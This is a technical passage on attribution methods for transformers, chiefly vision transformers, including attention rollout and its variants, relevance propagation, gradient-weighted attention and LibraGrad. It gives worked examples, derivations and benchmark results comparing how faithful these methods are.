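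Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a different problem with the proof. A maximum flow need not be unique. Suppose a middle token can receive 0.5 and pass it on to either of two patches. One solution gives all of it to the first patch and another gives all of it to the second, but the total is 0.5 in both. They report that this happens often in practice and add a penalty term that selects one solution. The objection applies to methods that read all the scores from one shared flow. Solving a separate problem for each token, as in the earlier example, gives each a definite value.

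### Rollout on images, and its variants

The original vision transformer paper made its rollout maps by averaging the 16 heads in each layer of ViT-L/16 and multiplying the matrices of all 24 layers. It concluded from the maps that the model attends to regions that are relevant for classification, and it printed a random selection of further examples, which is more than many later papers do. But seeing that a map covers the object shows only that the map is plausible. The paper's short description also doesn't mention the identity matrix, so readers can't be certain whether the calculation included it. In the three-token example, leaving it out would change the scores of a and b from 0.305 and 0.335 to 0.32 and 0.64.

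Researchers have since used rollout for purposes that don't require a faithful explanation. *SWAM* (2026) trains a small vision transformer to merge less important tokens as it runs, reducing 196 patch tokens to 100 in three stages. Rollout scores are the training target for predicting token importance at the first stage, and for this they only need to identify tokens that the network can do without.

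People often make rollout maps with code that Gildenblat published in 2020, which adds two settings to the original method. The first sets whether to combine the heads by their mean, maximum or minimum. In the earlier example, one head of twelve gives a patch a weight of 0.60 and the others give it zero, while all twelve give another patch 0.05. The mean makes the two patches equal. The maximum makes the first patch twelve times as strong as the second, and the minimum removes it. Neither the maximum nor the minimum follows from the derivation, because a layer adds up what its heads produce. The maximum might still be a sensible choice for someone who wants to see every patch that at least one head weighted heavily, as long as they state it in the caption.

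The second setting is a discard ratio, which sets the smallest attention weights to zero. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used a ratio of 0.8, keeping only the largest fifth of the weights, and describes the maps from higher ratios as crisper and more informative. One layer of ViT-B/16 has 38,809 attention weights, and a ratio of 0.9 leaves about 20 per row. In terms of the random walk, this removes the rare jumps. However, many rare jumps can add up to a sizable score for a patch, and high-norm tokens are likely to survive the cut because they attract some of the largest weights. The maps are crisper, but that isn't evidence that the discarded weights were noise. A deletion test at several ratios would provide such evidence. Without one, we can't tell whether a higher ratio does more than increase the map's contrast.

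Other variants replace the simple averaging of heads. *GMAR* (2025) argues that averaging ignores differences in the heads' importance, so it weights the heads using gradients. Ayyar and colleagues argue that averaging dilutes strong signals, so they keep the heads separate through the multiplication and filter out weak weights.

Keeping the heads separate has its own problem, because a product that links head 3 of one layer to head 3 of the next relies on arbitrary numbering. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in a single layer, along with their weights, would change these products but not the model's outputs. Averaging avoids this problem because the product of averaged matrices includes every route from any head in one layer to any head in the next. Abnar and Zuidema averaged for simplicity, and noted that following individual heads would require accounting for how the MLP mixes their outputs.

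### What the multiplication assumes

The equal weight of the residual connection and attention looks like a harmless convention, but it can decide the ranking. Let attention's share in each layer be α instead of ½, so that

```
Ã = (1 − α) I + α A
```

In the three-token example, the class token's scores then work out as

```
score of a = 0.9 α − 0.58 α²
score of b = 0.7 α − 0.06 α²
```

With α = 0.5 these are 0.305 and 0.335, as before. With α = 0.2 they are 0.157 and 0.138, so *a* comes first. The order flips at an α of about 0.38.

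A share of 0.2 is plausible, since Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of a token's updated vector in BERT comes from other tokens. But no single share is right for a whole model. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token of ViT-B/16 changes mostly in the second half of the network. A constant ½ therefore gives its early attention too much influence and its late attention too little. DINOv2 also scales each layer's additions by learned factors, which differ between the components of a vector.

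Leaving out the value vectors is probably just as serious, since rollout counts a large attention weight in full even when the value vector is near zero. Rollout scores also can't be negative, so two patches whose value vectors cancel both get positive scores, and a patch that counts against "dog" looks the same as one that counts for it. Rollout also ignores normalisation and the MLP, although a handful of MLP neurons can determine which patches attract attention in later layers.

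Finally, rollout does not use the classification head, so class-specific versions have to add gradients or relevance scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, 2021) uses relevance scores.

Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making many simplifying assumptions and advised caution in interpreting the weights. They also warned against applying the method unchanged to models in which each token attends only to earlier ones, because the scores would be biased towards the start of the text.

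### Why the rows become alike

Even if all of these assumptions held, multiplying many matrices would cause another problem. Two random walks that start from different tokens may land on the same token at any layer, and from then on they follow the same probabilities. After enough layers, where a walk ends hardly depends on where it began. The rows of R become nearly identical, so the map for the class token is nearly the same as the map for a patch of sky.

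The Dobrushin coefficient, written κ, measures how far this has gone. It is half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix P whose rows each sum to one:

```
κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of  Σⱼ |Pᵢⱼ − Pₖⱼ|
```

κ equals 1 if two of the rows place their weight on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all the rows are the same. Any two rows share at least 1 − κ of their weight.

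In layer 1 of the example, the rows of Ã for CLS and b are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0, 0, 1). They differ by 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.4, and no other pair differs by more, so κ = 0.7. In layer 2, CLS and b again differ the most, by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.5, which gives κ = 0.75. The full product is

```
CLS:  (0.36, 0.305, 0.335)
a:    (0.06, 0.57,  0.37)
b:    (0.06, 0.08,  0.86)
```

and its coefficient is 0.525, exactly 0.7 × 0.75. The coefficient of a product can never exceed the product of the coefficients. Usually it is a good deal smaller, because the two tokens that differ most in one layer are rarely the ones that the other layers keep furthest apart.

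Biccari and colleagues use this coefficient to quantify the loss. Let v be the average of the rows of R, and let d be the number of tokens. They prove that the largest distance between any row and v, measured by summed absolute differences, lies between κ and 2κ(d − 1)/d. When κ is small, every row is therefore close to v. In the example, v is about (0.16, 0.32, 0.52). Row b is furthest from v, at a distance of 0.68, within the predicted range of 0.525 to 0.70. With only two layers, where a walk starts still matters a lot.

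The rows of the product can be identical without being uniform. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is zero both when every token spreads its weight evenly and when every token puts all of its weight on the same token. A rollout map with one bright region can therefore come from a product in which the class token's row is the same as every other token's. The map alone doesn't show whether this has happened, but a simple check is to draw the map for a corner patch as well. If the two maps match, the bright region has little to do with the class token in particular.

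They measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, training models of different depths.

| Layers | κ of the rollout | R² on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.689 |

R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions account for, barely changes, while the coefficient κ falls by a factor of about 100,000, nearly halving with each layer. If every token attended equally to all the tokens, κ would be exactly ½ to the power of the number of layers, or 0.00000095 for 20 layers. The dependence of these rollouts on the starting token therefore shrinks almost as fast as it would if the attention had no pattern.

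The shared row v retained some pattern from training. Its distance from an even row was between 0.13 and 0.16 in the trained models, compared with 0.018 in models with random weights. The pattern is faint, since at a distance of 0.15, moving 7.5% of the weight would make the row even. It is also doubtful that the pattern shows which variables the model used. At most depths, at least half of the six variables that rollout ranked highest were also in the top six of a gradient-based method, but across all 72 variables the two rankings were close to unrelated. Biccari and colleagues therefore present these comparisons as exploratory.

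Multiplying attention across many layers can also make the map diffuse, a separate fault from equal rows. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that summing over all paths accumulates many weak, indistinct signals, especially in deep models with long inputs, where attention tends to spread out. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B answer 350 questions about short passages, and checked how well each method's scores picked out the words of the correct answer in the passage. Rollout scored 0.147 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.565 for AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation.

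They also removed words from the input, which is better evidence of faithfulness. The gap between removing the least and the most important words first was 0.082 for rollout, about zero for random scores and 0.323 for AttnLRP. So rollout carried some information about this model, but not much. This is a hard test for rollout, though, because each token in Llama attends only to earlier tokens, the setting Abnar and Zuidema had warned about. Vision transformers don't have that restriction.

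The final jump of each random walk determines where its score lands. Half of all walks make that jump in layer 1, a quarter in layer 2 and an eighth in layer 3. The attention of these three layers therefore determines the final jump in seven walks out of eight, however informative the later layers are. This is one reason to leave early layers out of the explanation.

### A collapse that the model doesn't undergo

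Rola computed the rollout of DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, for each of 512 photographs, using only the attention among patch tokens, and averaged the results. The coefficient of the average was 0.0022, so any two patches share at least 99.78% of their rollout weight. The coefficient was 0.093 for the small version of DINOv2 and 0.075 for the base version, which have 12 layers each.

Averaging over photographs can only make the rows more alike, so a single image's rollout may have collapsed less. In each layer, κ(Ã) is at most ½(1 + κ(A)), and multiplying these limits over the layers gives an upper bound on κ for the image's whole rollout. For DINOv2-L this bound averaged 0.065 over the 512 photographs, so even for individual images, two patches have on average at least 93.5% of their weight in common. The bounds for the small and base versions averaged 0.44 and 0.36, so their patches' weights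 could differ much more.

Rola's main result is that the limit for one layer is exact if, in some maximally different pair of tokens, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Two tokens that attend only to each other break this condition completely. In that case κ(A) is 1, but averaging A with the identity matrix makes both rows (½, ½), so κ(Ã) is 0. Among DINOv2's patches, the condition held in practically every layer for every image, compared with 64% of cases in ViT-B/16.

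The upper bound for the whole network was still five to thirty times too high, mostly because bounds that are exact for single layers don't stay exact when multiplied together. A better way to measure how far a rollout has collapsed is to calculate κ for the full rollout matrix, which takes one extra line of code once the matrix has been computed.

The collapse happens only in the rollout, because DINOv2's actual patch features are good enough to label every pixel of an image and to estimate depth from a single photograph. If the simplified layer from the start of this section were accurate, the final patch tokens of DINOv2-L would be R times the input tokens. Since the rows of R are nearly identical, these tokens would all be nearly the same vector, and no classifier could tell a patch of dog from a patch of grass.

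Rola concludes that whatever keeps the tokens distinct must lie in what rollout omits, namely the value projections, the MLP, normalisation and DINOv2's learned weighting of the residual connection. Rola calls this a caution about rollout rather than a discovery about DINOv2. That seems right, and it is a problem for rollout heat maps. The omitted parts are too important to treat as small corrections, because without them rollout fails to predict that the tokens stay distinct, which is one of the most basic facts about the output. A rollout map of a deep model could still rank the patches usefully, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this, and only a deletion test can establish it.

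Rollout's problems may not come from the multiplication itself. Mehri and colleagues write rollout as a general update rule that accepts any matrix of contributions between a layer's tokens, so one can keep the product and replace ½(I + A) with a matrix that more closely describes what each layer does.

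## Adding token contents and class information to attention

Rollout ignores the contents of the token vectors and gives the same map for an image whichever class is being explained. Most work on token contents has been done on text models, where researchers measured the vectors that the attention weights multiply. For image models, the more common fix is to multiply the weights by gradients of a class score, which makes the map depend on the class and also on the vectors.

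### Measuring what a token passes on

When a head gives token j a weight α, token j contributes the vector α f(xⱼ) to the head's output, where f(xⱼ) is j's value vector after the output projection. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed replacing the weight with the length of this vector, ‖α f(xⱼ)‖. In the earlier example of two patches with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this ranks the second patch first because the first has a near-zero value vector. With several heads, one adds the vectors before measuring the length. If a patch contributes (1, 0) through one head and (−1, 0) through another, the total length is zero because the two contributions cancel.

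In BERT, the correction is small for most tokens and large for a few. The length of f(x) was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for its head, but it was small for the separator token and punctuation. Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and word frequency rank was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues also used an outside standard to check how well attention in a German-to-English translation model could identify which German word each English word came from. The lengths gave more accurate alignments than the weights did.

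A length doesn't depend on direction, however. Two patches that send (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both look important even though they cancel.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the lengths to a whole model. In each layer of BERT, they split a token's new vector into one part per source token and count the residual connection as part of the token's contribution to itself. They then carry the parts through both of the layer's normalisation steps. Normalisation looks like an obstacle because it divides by the standard deviation of the complete vector, but dividing every part by that same number keeps the sum correct:

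```
normalise(z) = Σₖ γ · (zₖ − mean(zₖ)) / std(z) + β      where z = Σₖ zₖ
```

Here γ and β are the learned scale and offset. The lengths of the parts form a matrix for each layer, and GlobEnc multiplies these matrices as rollout does. GlobEnc leaves out the MLP's output because the MLP contains a non-linear function that can't be split into parts this way.

The table gives the average rank correlation between several versions of this product and gradient × input, which multiplies each input vector by the gradient of the true class's score. The three tasks are sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

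| What the layer matrices contain | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Vector lengths, residual, first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
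| Vector lengths, residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the vectors and from measuring the residual connection instead of assuming that it supplies half of the output. Adding only the first normalisation ruins the result, and adding the second as well restores it, probably because their learned scales largely offset each other. Accounting for more of a layer can therefore make the map worse. ViT normalises before attention, so it may not have this problem.

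These correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, which may itself be wrong. In a later deletion test on SST-2, GlobEnc had an AOPC of 0.307 and gradient × input had 0.310, so GlobEnc was no more faithful than the gradient method whose rankings it had come close to matching.

### Carrying the vectors through the whole network

ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), scores each part by its distance from the complete output of the attention step instead of by its length, so a part that points away from the output gets a lower score. Like GlobEnc, it then reduces each part to one number and multiplies the layers' matrices.

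Reducing each patch's contribution to its length discards information that later layers use. Suppose a token's vector after layer 1 is (0, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from patch p and (−3, 1) from patch q. The lengths are 3 and 3.16, so p and q get nearly equal shares. But if layer 2 uses only the second number, p contributes nothing to what follows.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the vectors instead. Every token i has one vector xᵢ←ₖ for each input token k, and these vectors add up to the token's actual vector. Leaving aside normalisation and biases, an attention step changes them to

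```
xᵢ←ₖ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼ←ₖ · Wₕ
```

where A holds the weights of head h and Wₕ combines its value and output projections. Normalisation works as in GlobEnc. For the MLP, DecompX replaces each neuron's activation function with a straight line through zero and the neuron's current position. If the function turns an input of 2 into 1.954, for example, every part of that input gets multiplied by 0.977. The classification head finally turns the class token's parts into one signed number per input token, and these add up to the class score.

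The straight line describes the neuron's current state and can't predict how the neuron would respond to a change. Suppose a neuron outputs zero for any negative input, and patch p contributes 3 to its input while patch q contributes −4. The output is zero and neither patch gets any credit, but removing q would raise the output to 3.

On SST-2, DecompX reached an AOPC of 0.627, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. On three other text datasets it beat the next best method by 0.07 to 0.14. When Modarressi and colleagues removed one component of DecompX at a time, removing the classification head hurt the results most, more than removing the MLP or the biases. So a good part of its lead over GlobEnc and ALTI comes from using class information, which neither of those methods does. They also showed that keeping the vectors helps by itself, since DecompX still beat GlobEnc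 without the classification head, the MLP and the biases.

For ViT-B/16, keeping the vectors means storing 197 vectors for each of 197 tokens, or about 30 million numbers per layer instead of 150,000. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it gives a patch no credit for directing attention to another patch.

DecompX did much less well on images. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) tested a version without biases on ViT-B with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed parts of each image, starting with those a method ranked most important, and scored the method by the loss of accuracy, so higher is better. DecompX scored 37.8, above random order (26.5) and rollout (35.4) but below plain last-layer attention (44.6).

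### Relevance and gradients for a chosen class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed the first widely used class-specific method for vision transformers, which later papers call Transformer Attribution. It works as follows:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. Pass this relevance back through the network, with each layer sharing it among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions.
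3. At each attention matrix, multiply the relevance of every entry by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers and take the class token's row.

In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplying matching entries and ⁺ for setting negative ones to zero,

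```
Āₗ = I + meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺
C  = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā₁
```

The same three researchers soon simplified this. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the relevance and multiplied the gradient by the attention weight itself. Later work calls this version GenAtt or GAE. It starts with R = I and updates R layer by layer, beginning with the first:

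```
Bₗ = meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺
R  ← R + Bₗ R
```

Since R + BR equals (I + B)R, the result is again a product over layers. GenAtt needs only the attention matrices and their gradients, which take a few lines of code to record, whereas Transformer Attribution needs a custom backward rule for every type of layer. The paper also extends GenAtt to models that combine images with text.

Both papers tested ViT-Base on ImageNet's validation set by masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. The maps used in these removal tests explain the predicted class. The segmentation scores come from 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Partial LRP uses relevance only to weight the heads of the last layer. All figures are percentages.

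| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| Relevance propagation alone | 43.49 | 41.94 | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
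| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 | 61.95 |
| GenAtt | 54.61 | 17.32 | not tested | not tested |

Transformer Attribution clearly beats last-layer attention. Its lead over rollout is smaller, at 3.0 points when the most important pixels are removed first and 1.1 when the least important are. Neither paper's ImageNet table includes a random map, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance these scores are. The segmentation columns, which measure plausibility, show a larger gap than the removal tests.

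GenAtt does about as well as Transformer Attribution, and Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation was unnecessary here. Relevance alone does badly in the table, and its map hardly depends on the class. Its score was 41.94 for the predicted class and 41.93 for the true one. Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 when it was used to explain the true class instead of the predicted one, which is modest evidence that its maps follow the class. The improvement can't be large, because the predicted and true classes are the same for most images.

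The ablations for Transformer Attribution further separate the effects of its components. With the most important pixels removed first, using only the last layer's matrix gave a score of 18.01. Weighting last-layer attention by relevance and gradients therefore accounts for six of the seven points between raw attention and the full method, and the other eleven layers account for one. A variant that kept relevance but replaced the gradients with attention weights scored 18.23, so gradients and relevance seem to overlap a good deal.

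### What the gradient already contains

GenAtt uses no value vectors explicitly, but its gradients contain them. Within one head, the attention step gives token i the sum of Aᵢⱼ vⱼ W over all tokens j. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the class score with respect to this sum. By the chain rule,

```
∂score/∂Aᵢⱼ        = gᵢ · (vⱼ W)
Aᵢⱼ · ∂score/∂Aᵢⱼ  = gᵢ · (Aᵢⱼ vⱼ W)
```

The second line measures how far the weighted vector from Kobayashi and colleagues' length measurements points in the direction that raises the class score. A token with a near-zero value vector gets a near-zero score however much attention it receives. A long vector also scores near zero if moving in its direction doesn't change the class score. GenAtt therefore corrects both faults with one multiplication, and its success provides little evidence about attention weights alone. The gradient also removes rows that don't affect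 the label, such as the 196 patch rows in the last layer of ViT-B/16.

The husky photograph shows what this means for a class-specific map. Suppose a head in the last layer gives the snow a weight of 0.3 and the fur a weight of 0.5, with these gradients:

| Score to explain | Gradient for snow | Gradient for fur | Snow in the map | Fur in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Husky" | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
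| "Malamute" | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "Husky" minus "malamute" | 3.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The rows use the same attention weights and differ only in their gradients. The last row shows why "husky" won, which neither of the separate maps does. Any method that starts from a gradient can use the difference between two scores this way, but published comparisons nearly always explain a single class.

Setting negative products to zero leaves the snow dark in the "malamute" map, so a reader can't tell whether the snow counted against the class or had no effect. The methods also discard negative products before they average the heads. If the snow contributes 0.6 through one head and −0.6 through another, the resulting average is 0.3, although the net contribution is zero.

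Multiplying the layers also means less here than it does in rollout. For two layers,

```
(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁
```

In rollout, the rows of each attention matrix sum to one, so the rows of the product A₂A₁ do too, and indirect paths count as much as direct ones. Chefer and colleagues note that gradients typically make the entries of B small. If the rows of B₁ and B₂ sum to 0.01, those of B₂B₁ sum to 0.0001, and the map is practically the sum of the class token's rows of B over all layers. GenAtt therefore avoids rollout's collapse, in which every token ends up with the same row. But its map barely traces information that reached the class token through another patch, which rollout was originally meant to trace.

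### TokenTM

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, designed a method for vision transformers that adds token contents to GenAtt explicitly. TokenTM compares each token's vector E before a layer's transformation with the vector Ẽ after it. For attention, the transformation consists of the value and output projections. The token's weight depends on how much longer the vector has become and how closely it keeps its direction:

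```
wⱼ = (‖Ẽⱼ‖ / ‖Eⱼ‖) · exp(cos(Eⱼ, Ẽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(cos(Eₖ, Ẽₖ))
Uₗ = I + meanₕ ( (∇Aₗ)⁺ ⊙ (Aₗ · diag(w)) )
```

TokenTM uses a simpler matrix, I + diag(w), for the MLP. It multiplies all these matrices together, starting from the lengths of the input tokens.

Wu and colleagues measured how much each component adds, using ViT-B on ImageNet. For the removal test, they report the area under the accuracy curve as pixels are removed, starting with the most important.

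| Version | Most important first (lower is better) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × attention, no combination of layers | 31.95 | 33.42 |
| All layers combined | 16.98 | 58.34 |
| With lengths | 16.28 | 59.59 |
| With lengths and directions (TokenTM) | 16.18 | 60.29 |

Attention weights are never negative, so clipping the gradient before or after multiplying by them gives the same result. The second version therefore follows GenAtt's formula, and the token measures improve on it by 0.8 points out of a total gain of 15.8. They add so little because, by the chain rule, the gradient already includes the value vectors. On DeiT, a vision transformer trained with labels on ImageNet, the gap was even smaller (15.75 for TokenTM and 15.88 for GenAtt).

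Much of the jump from 31.95 to 16.98 may come from starting at an uninformative place in the network. The first version in the table applies its formula to the input tokens and does worse than raw last-layer attention did in the test by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. This difference in starting points may explain why the jump is so much larger than in the ablation of Transformer Attribution, where combining layers gained only one point.

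The direction measure is also hard to justify. It gives more weight to tokens that keep their direction, but a projection that changes a token's direction can affect the class score just as much. The exponentials are divided by their sum over all 197 tokens, so this factor averages about 0.005, which brings every layer's matrix even closer to the identity. Mehri and colleagues tested both methods and found that TokenTM scored slightly below GenAtt on ViT-B (56.8 against 58.2, where higher is better) but slightly above it on average across six other models (49.8 against 48.7).

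### Conservation, and what breaks it

Relevance propagation can offer more than a ranking. If relevance starts out equal to the class score and every layer passes on exactly as much as it receives, the patches' relevances add up to the score. A patch with a relevance of 2 then accounts for a fifth of a score of 10. This property is called conservation, and a linear layer without biases satisfies it if it shares out relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

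```
Rⱼ = Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ / zᵢ) · Rᵢ      where zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ aⱼ  and  zᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ
```

If an output of 4 is the sum of 6 and −2, those inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same answer in this case, but the agreement fails in three places inside a transformer:

- **Products.** Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For 3 × 4 = 12, input times gradient gives each factor 12, a total of 24.
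- **Softmax.** Two patches with scores of 5 get weights of ½ each. Raising both scores equally changes nothing, so for the first weight the rule gives 5 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.25 = 0, and the relevance disappears.
- **Normalisation.** Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result practically unchanged, so input times gradient sums to almost zero.

Residual connections conserve total relevance, but the relevance of each path can become very large. For example, if the two paths add 1,000 and −999 to give 1, they receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer, Gur and Wolf therefore rescale the relevance at each matrix product and residual addition to keep the total fixed. Their final map still doesn't add up to the class score, because they then multiply by gradients, drop negative values and combine the layers.

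Ali and colleagues (2022) restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become linear, and relevance flows only through the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance into the attention weights. It splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, approximates the softmax locally with a Taylor expansion, and passes relevance through normalisation unchanged. It can therefore credit a patch for directing attention elsewhere, which the rules of Ali and colleagues can't do.

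*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments of attention. Its version of the softmax approximation retained 29% of the relevance, while treating attention weights as constants retained 82%. On ViT-B, the approximation located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. HiLRP treats the weights as constants, so it explains how the model used its attention weights but not why it assigned them as it did.

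HiLRP's purpose is to extend conservation to vision transformers that shrink the grid of tokens as they go, such as Swin and PVT. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations in these models into four types, each with its own rule:

| Operation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Value projection | Share relevance in proportion to contributions |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as a constant |
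| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Treat the divisor or gate as a constant |
| Rearrangement | Cutting an image into windows | Copy relevance to the new position |

Swin's patch merging, for example, joins four neighbouring tokens into one long vector and applies a linear map. Joining the tokens only rearranges their values, so patch merging needs no rule beyond the existing one for linear layers. If each step conserves relevance, any sequence of steps also conserves it.

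To show why this matters, they also applied AttnLRP to such models without rules for the new operations. The table gives the total relevance at the input as a fraction of the class score, where 1 is exact, and the share of 100 images where the map peaked on the object.

| Model | Sum, AttnLRP | Sum, HiLRP | On the object, AttnLRP | On the object, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
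| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's sums are far from 1, but its maps still point to the object in at least 80% of images. A pointing test therefore can't detect that the relevance no longer represents a share of the score. HiLRP does better, but it isn't exact, and on EfficientViT-B1 its map accounts for only 13% of the score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to a rule for the patch embedding and convolutional layers that favours positive contributions and makes the map less noisy.

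They also compared maps with Shapley values estimated for segments within 50 images, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 on the small Swin, 0.53 on PVT and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08, so HiLRP had a clear advantage only on EfficientViT. On the plain ViT-B, HiLRP's highest point fell on the object in 70% of images, compared with 78% for AttnLRP and 93% for Grad-CAM. There is thus less reason to choose HiLRP for a standard vision transformer than for EfficientViT.

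Conservation is also easy to satisfy without explaining anything. Dividing the class score equally among the 196 patches conserves it but produces a uniform map. Conservation lets a reader interpret the numbers as shares of the score, but checking whether the right patches received those shares requires a removal test.

### Unbalanced gradients

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar identified the same three trouble spots by studying gradient methods. They proved that in networks of linear layers, simple activation functions and residual connections, multiplying inputs and biases by their gradients recovers the output exactly. This does not hold for transformers, because products count twice and quotients cancel to zero. Layers with these operations therefore distort the gradients reaching everything before them, which could explain why methods that worked on convolutional networks do badly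 on vision transformers.

LibraGrad corrects the backward pass and leaves the prediction unchanged. It treats attention weights, the divisor in normalisation and the gating part of activation functions as constants. Where a model multiplies two parallel branches of its MLP, it halves the gradient of each. Any gradient method can then use the corrected gradients without extra computation. The table gives scores for ViT-B on ImageNet, again measured by the loss of accuracy when the parts ranked most important are removed first. Random order scores 26.5 and last-layer attention scores 44.6.

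| Method | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| GenAtt | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| TokenTM | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| HiResCAM | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| XGradCAM+ (a Grad-CAM variant) | 38.6 | 63.9 |

FullGrad+ computes input × gradient for the vectors entering every layer, then sums the results and the biases' contributions. Across seven other models, most of them larger, LibraGrad raised FullGrad+'s average from 40.6 to 64.2 and its average precision at segmentation from 43.4 to 67.9. GenAtt gained only about three points on the six of these models that have a class token. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformer-specific methods are unnecessary once the gradients are balanced.

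The paper calls the improvement universal, which is slightly too strong. On the MURA bone X-rays, the correction lowered input × gradient's score from 25.5 to 21.6, and on one large model it lowered TokenTM's from 39.6 to 38.3. Still, gains are far more common than losses, and most are much larger.

Mehri and colleagues tested which corrections matter by switching them off on EVA2-S, a small modern vision transformer. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with every correction on, 65.2 without the attention correction, and 49.9 without the normalisation correction. With both of those off it scored 61.2, so correcting attention alone was worse than correcting neither. GlobEnc's result with one normalisation follows the same pattern. Checking that the full set of rules is implemented is important because an incomplete version can still produce a reasonable-looking map.

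LibraGrad also helps explain DecompX's weak result on images. Holding the attention weights, divisors and activation slopes constant makes the network linear in its input tokens, apart from biases. In a linear network, following each token's contribution forward gives the same result as multiplying the token by the gradient. DecompX and LibraGrad's input × gradient should therefore nearly agree on ViT-B, and they scored 37.8 and 38.6. The gradient version needs one backward pass instead of 197 vectors per token. Relevance propagation is closely related, and the versions by Ali et al. and Achtibat et al. scored 33.3 and 38.5 in the same test. All four methods account for much more of the network than last-layer attention does, but they ranked the parts of the image less faithfully.

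FullGrad+ scores 63.1 and input × gradient scores 38.6. This difference must come almost entirely from the deeper layers, since both methods use corrected gradients and the biases made little difference on EVA2-S. Summing the layers' maps breaks conservation, because each layer's map, together with the later biases, already accounts for the whole score. It also assigns a late token's contribution to the patch where that token started, as a last-layer attention map does. The strong result supports the evidence from Ghiasi and colleagues that features stay tied to their regions until the last layer.

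A faithful map doesn't have to be an attention map. FullGrad+ doesn't use attention weights as scores, and LibraGrad improved gradient methods even on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. Successful methods that do use attention weights, such as GenAtt, multiply them by a gradient. GenAtt scores 58.2 on ViT-B, compared with 35.4 for rollout, which combines the same attention matrices in the same order but without the gradient.

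## Leaving early layers out of the explanation

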